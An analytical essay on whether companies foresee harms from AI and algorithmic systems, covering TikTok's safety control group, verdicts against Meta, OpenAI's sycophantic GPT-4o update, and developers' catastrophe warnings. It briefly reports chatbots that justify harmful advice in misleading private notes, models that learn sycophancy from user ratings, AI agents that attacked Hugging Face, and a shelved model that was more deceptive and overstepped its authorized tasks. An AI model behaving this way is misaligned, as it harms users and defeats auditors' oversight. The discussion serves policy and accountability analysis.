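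Written reasoning can mislead even when there is plenty of it. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained chatbots reason in private notes before it answered. Before giving a vulnerable user harmful advice, it almost always justified the advice in those notes as good for the user. An auditor who trusted the notes would have concluded that the chatbot cared about people's welfare.

X-corp's system is easier to audit than a language model in one respect, because an A/B testing system has to record which versions it tried and how each one scored. Even if nobody can explain why a version won, an auditor can look up the winner, install it, and notice that it sends twice as many meeting requests. Harm aimed at a small group is harder to find this way. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the bad behavior appeared only with certain kinds of users, and checking for it properly required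 conversations like those used in training, which normally only the developer has.

### Audits and data access under current law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders the broadest access. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including serious harm to people's mental well-being, and pay for an independent audit every year. Regulators can require them to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a regulator have also been able to request internal data to study these risks. The European Commission's rules for these requests give A/B test results as an example of such data.

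These rules might not apply to X-corp. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads information to the public, and an app that passes meeting requests between colleagues may not qualify, however many users it has. Even if the rules did apply, approved researchers could request data but could not order a new experiment. If X-corp had only assigned versions of the app to individuals, the researchers would receive accurate records of tests that could not have detected the harm.

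California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. X-corp's harm is gradual, so it falls outside that definition. Developers must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. Paskov and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to report publicly on safety evaluations.

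The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that AI systems be intelligible. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, require that a system be transparent enough for the organizations using it to interpret its output. This is meant to help a bank or an employer use the system properly, not to help outsiders investigate the company that made it. Software that tests versions of a scheduling app is also not on the high-risk list. None of these laws would oblige X-corp to build a testing system that its auditors could understand, or to run the kind of test that would make understanding it unnecessary.

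## Company records, court cases and developers' own statements

Lawsuits, leaks and a company's own announcements are the main ways outsiders learn what the company expected. This evidence varies in strength. An internal document can record what staff thought, while a complaint contains only one side's allegations. A verdict comes after both sides have presented evidence, though a higher court may overturn it. A settlement usually ends a case without a finding about who was right.

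### TikTok's control group

In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop it from showing people long runs of videos on themes such as sadness or extreme dieting. The company kept about 10% of its American users, roughly 15 million people, on the old version as a control group. The main source is an internal document from March 2023. A court has sealed it, but *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes parts of it. TikTok's staff wrote that the decision had been "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU ...".

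TikTok compiled the document after journalists asked about teenagers' safety, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. It covers a 16-year-old boy in the control group who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's reviewers looked at the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and that almost 10% broke the company's rules. These figures can't establish why he died. TikTok told Congress in May 2023 that it did not believe use of the platform had caused any suicides, and it did not mention the test in those answers. His parents sued, but a judge dismissed the case under Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. An appeal is pending.

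TikTok calls the test routine and says it has since refined its methods. Control groups are normal, and a company can't tell whether a safeguard works without one. An auditor of X-corp would want one too. People in TikTok's control group had at least as much protection as every user had before the change.

The test's design is harder to defend. It ran for up to a year, whereas the internal reviewers recommended seven days and a control group of less than 1%. A former leader of a TikTok safety team, who had not known about the test, told Bloomberg that the group was too large and should have excluded minors.

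A rough calculation suggests that a 1% control group could have detected any large effect on daily use, and that the other 13.5 million people in the 10% group made the estimate more precise. If half of TikTok's 150 million American users opened the app on a given day, the usual margin of error on the change's effect would be about 0.08 percentage points, or 120,000 daily users, with a 1% group. With a 10% group it would be about 0.03 points, or 40,000 users. A bigger group also helps to measure rare harms, but the quoted passage mentions only daily users and "core metrics".

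The case resembles X-corp's in some ways and differs in others:

| | X-corp | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | To find versions that attract more users | To measure how a safety change affected daily use |
| Source of the harm | The testing system learns a harmful strategy by itself | People decided to leave some users without a safeguard |
| What staff knew | Some complain that the company doesn't check for harm | Staff had identified a danger and built a response to it |
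| Obstacle for outsiders | Nobody can understand the system | The company kept the test private, and a court sealed the document |
| What outsiders found | No conclusive evidence | An internal explanation in plain English |
| What the company did next | It carried on as before | It says it refined its testing |

TikTok's staff seem to have known more than anyone at X-corp, because they could hardly balance safety against measurement without seeing that they were giving up some safety. That points toward Type 4. But a company that cared nothing about the harm would not have built the safeguard and given it to most of its users. Critch and Russell's argument also fits the case only in part. Outsiders did need evidence, as they say, but secrecy kept it from them, and they could have read the document without understanding the algorithm.

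How much harm TikTok expected is still unclear. In a letter, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked what evidence the company had, when the test began, that repeated exposure to such videos could hurt people (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). They also asked who had approved the test and whether TikTok had ever dropped a safety feature because it might reduce engagement. The senators accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but objected that TikTok was trying to put a price on safety. They wanted answers by September 1, 2026. TikTok did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the letter. The day after the deadline, *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (Roman, 2026) reported that Blumenthal was demanding answers, and no reply appears to have become public since.

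New York has made separate allegations. Its 2024 complaint, summarized in a New York court ruling (2026), accuses TikTok of using addictive features to raise profits at the expense of young people's mental health. According to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026), the state also alleges that TikTok gave some minors safety features that did nothing, in experiments that measured engagement and advertising revenue. TikTok disputes this. If the state proved it, the case for Type 4 would be stronger, because the company would have misled those users as well as leaving them unprotected.

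### Verdicts and a settlement against Meta

Two juries ruled against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on consecutive days in March 2026. In New Mexico, the state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing that they weren't. The jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive platforms and awarded one young user $6 million. Meta has appealed that verdict, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

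The Los Angeles verdict is compatible with Type 3 as well as Type 4, because a company can be negligent without expecting harm if a reasonable company in its place would have foreseen it. The New Mexico case comes closer to TASRA's third question, since the state's argument depended on what Meta knew.

Meta argued in the March litigation that the evidence was too weak to blame its products, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). Mike Masnick objects to the legal theory in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), arguing that the plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by suing over the design of the platforms instead of their content. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same endless scrolling and recommendations, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody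 would become addicted to it, he argues, so the content must be causing the harm.

Masnick's example shows that design alone isn't enough to cause harm, but content alone may not be either. Most of the videos in TikTok's internal review were within its rules, and the safeguard was meant to break up long runs of them. One sad video may be harmless when hundreds in a row are not, and the algorithm determines how many a person sees. That makes the company partly responsible in TASRA's terms, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because Masnick would reply that arranging other people's posts is the kind of editorial decision that Section 230 protects.

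In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Newsroom America puts the possible total at $18 billion. The settlement ended the trial, so no jury decided what Meta had known in that case. The large sum suggests Meta thought it might lose, but companies also settle to avoid years of bad publicity.

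More of the company's files became public in October. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta had set an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to a decline in mental health, and had rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. The campaign against Haidt is weak evidence of what Meta expected, since its staff may sincerely have thought he was wrong. The rebuffed studies matter more, because if managers turned them down for fear of the results, their conduct would come close to willful blindness.

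### The disincentive to do internal research

Using a company's research against it in court may discourage other companies from doing any. TikTok's reviewers examined one boy's account in detail, and their report is now the most damaging evidence against the company. Lawyers at other companies could reasonably conclude that studying users' well-being is a legal liability.

The incentive not to investigate harms is strongest in cases like New Mexico's, where the state accused Meta of hiding what it knew. Ignorance is a weaker defense against a negligence claim, because the jury considers what the company should have known. Juries could reduce the incentive further by treating a refusal to investigate as evidence against the company.

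Companies are unlikely to give up research altogether, because they need it to run their products. They are more likely to keep measuring daily use but stop measuring well-being. Their A/B tests would then resemble X-corp's and would leave no record of harm for managers or plaintiffs to find.

One solution is to make the research compulsory, as Critch and Russell propose when they ask large companies to keep accounts of their users' well-being. Companies could not then protect themselves by choosing not to measure harm. Another is to keep some findings out of court, as a legal privilege already does for many of the medical error reports that American hospitals share with safety organizations. A similar rule for technology companies might produce more research, but it would also hide the records that show whether a company foresaw a harm. Giving regulators the findings, even if plaintiffs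 could not see them, would preserve some accountability.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI described what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The account is candid, though OpenAI chose what to include.

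The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Chatbots trained on the same kind of feedback learned to mislead people in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then tried the model on a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to earn approval was likely to do well. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the company's checks before release specifically measured sycophancy. Managers went with the good test results over the impressions of a few testers and launched the update, a decision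 OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company also promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests looked good.

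This was probably a Type 3 harm. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers' unease was about tone and style, and nothing in the account suggests that managers expected substantial harm. The company also changed course, unlike X-corp, where there never seems to be a convenient time to do so. But OpenAI's decision was easier, because the update was only days old, the previous version was ready to use, and the company's growth didn't yet depend on the new one.

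Since May 2025, OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that sycophancy can raise concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. If a later model caused the same kind of harm, the company would find it much harder to say the harm was unexpected.

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states present sycophancy as a way to increase engagement and make people dependent. They also argue that whistleblowers' warnings should have made OpenAI aware of the dangers. The suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they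 are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones.

Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes a description of the company's conduct as "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful". No court has yet decided whether any of those words apply. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. Newsroom America expects it to also argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California filed its own suit in November, which also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

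The suits, too, could discourage candor. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident in which its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that publishes a frank account of a failure helps its competitors avoid the same mistake, but the account may also be used against it in court.

### Developers who warn of catastrophe and continue

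Leading AI developers say publicly that they expect serious risks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI systems that could soon automate AI research. The signers saw "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. As a reason for not simply slowing down, they cited the "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries to keep going unless their rivals slow down too. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace.

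In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) worried after the Hugging Face incident that a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its rivals. Limiting the rate of progress, however, would require companies to coordinate, in some cases with the government's help.

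In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping AI development altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. On the last point, Amodei adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Amodei also argues that a careful company can make the whole industry safer. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and those companies often become more interested in the same practices.

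Whether this counts as willful indifference depends partly on when one measures the risk. Amodei thinks the risks of AI are serious but that the right choices can make them very small. Anthropic might answer no to TASRA's third question if it is about the risk that remains after every planned safeguard. The answer is surely yes if the question is about the risk from the industry as it operates now, though the harm might then belong to Type 1 because many companies contribute to it.

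The weak form of the competitive argument is that stopping would achieve nothing if a rival took the company's place. The strong form, which is Amodei's, is that the company's presence makes disaster less likely. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic closes and 8% if it carries on. Carrying on would then be the safer choice, even though the company would be accepting an 8% risk. But Amodei concedes that a company at the front also accelerates the field. If that effect raised the risk of carrying on to 12%, the argument would fail. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, so the company's belief that it is helping is very hard to test.

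Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf questions whether an industry with so much at stake should regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. This matters for the promise to stop because that promise depends on Anthropic's beliefs, and it gives little protection if outsiders can't see what would change them.

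Kayser-Bril goes further and treats the warnings as a strategy. In March 2023, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, and by Kayser-Bril's account none of them observed it. Lawmakers were then discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and talk of the end of civilization made these problems seem minor. If Kayser-Bril is right, the developers don't expect a catastrophe, so that harm would not be Type 4, though the known harms they distract people from might be.

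This theory explains the executives' behavior better than that of the hundreds of less prominent employees who signed the July statement. A company that only wants to avoid regulation now also takes a considerable risk by describing its own technology as so dangerous. The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Even so, a sincere warning can serve a company's interests, particularly if the resulting rules are easier for large companies to follow.

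In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had expected to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and how it reported its own actions. OpenAI had released a model in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but this time it had clearer evidence of a problem, in the form of test results, and it canceled the launch.

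The decision is good evidence that competition doesn't force a company to release every model it builds, but weaker evidence that a company would slow its research for safety. OpenAI could keep selling the previous model while it worked on a better one, whereas a company that slowed its research while its competitors didn't would risk falling behind on every later model.
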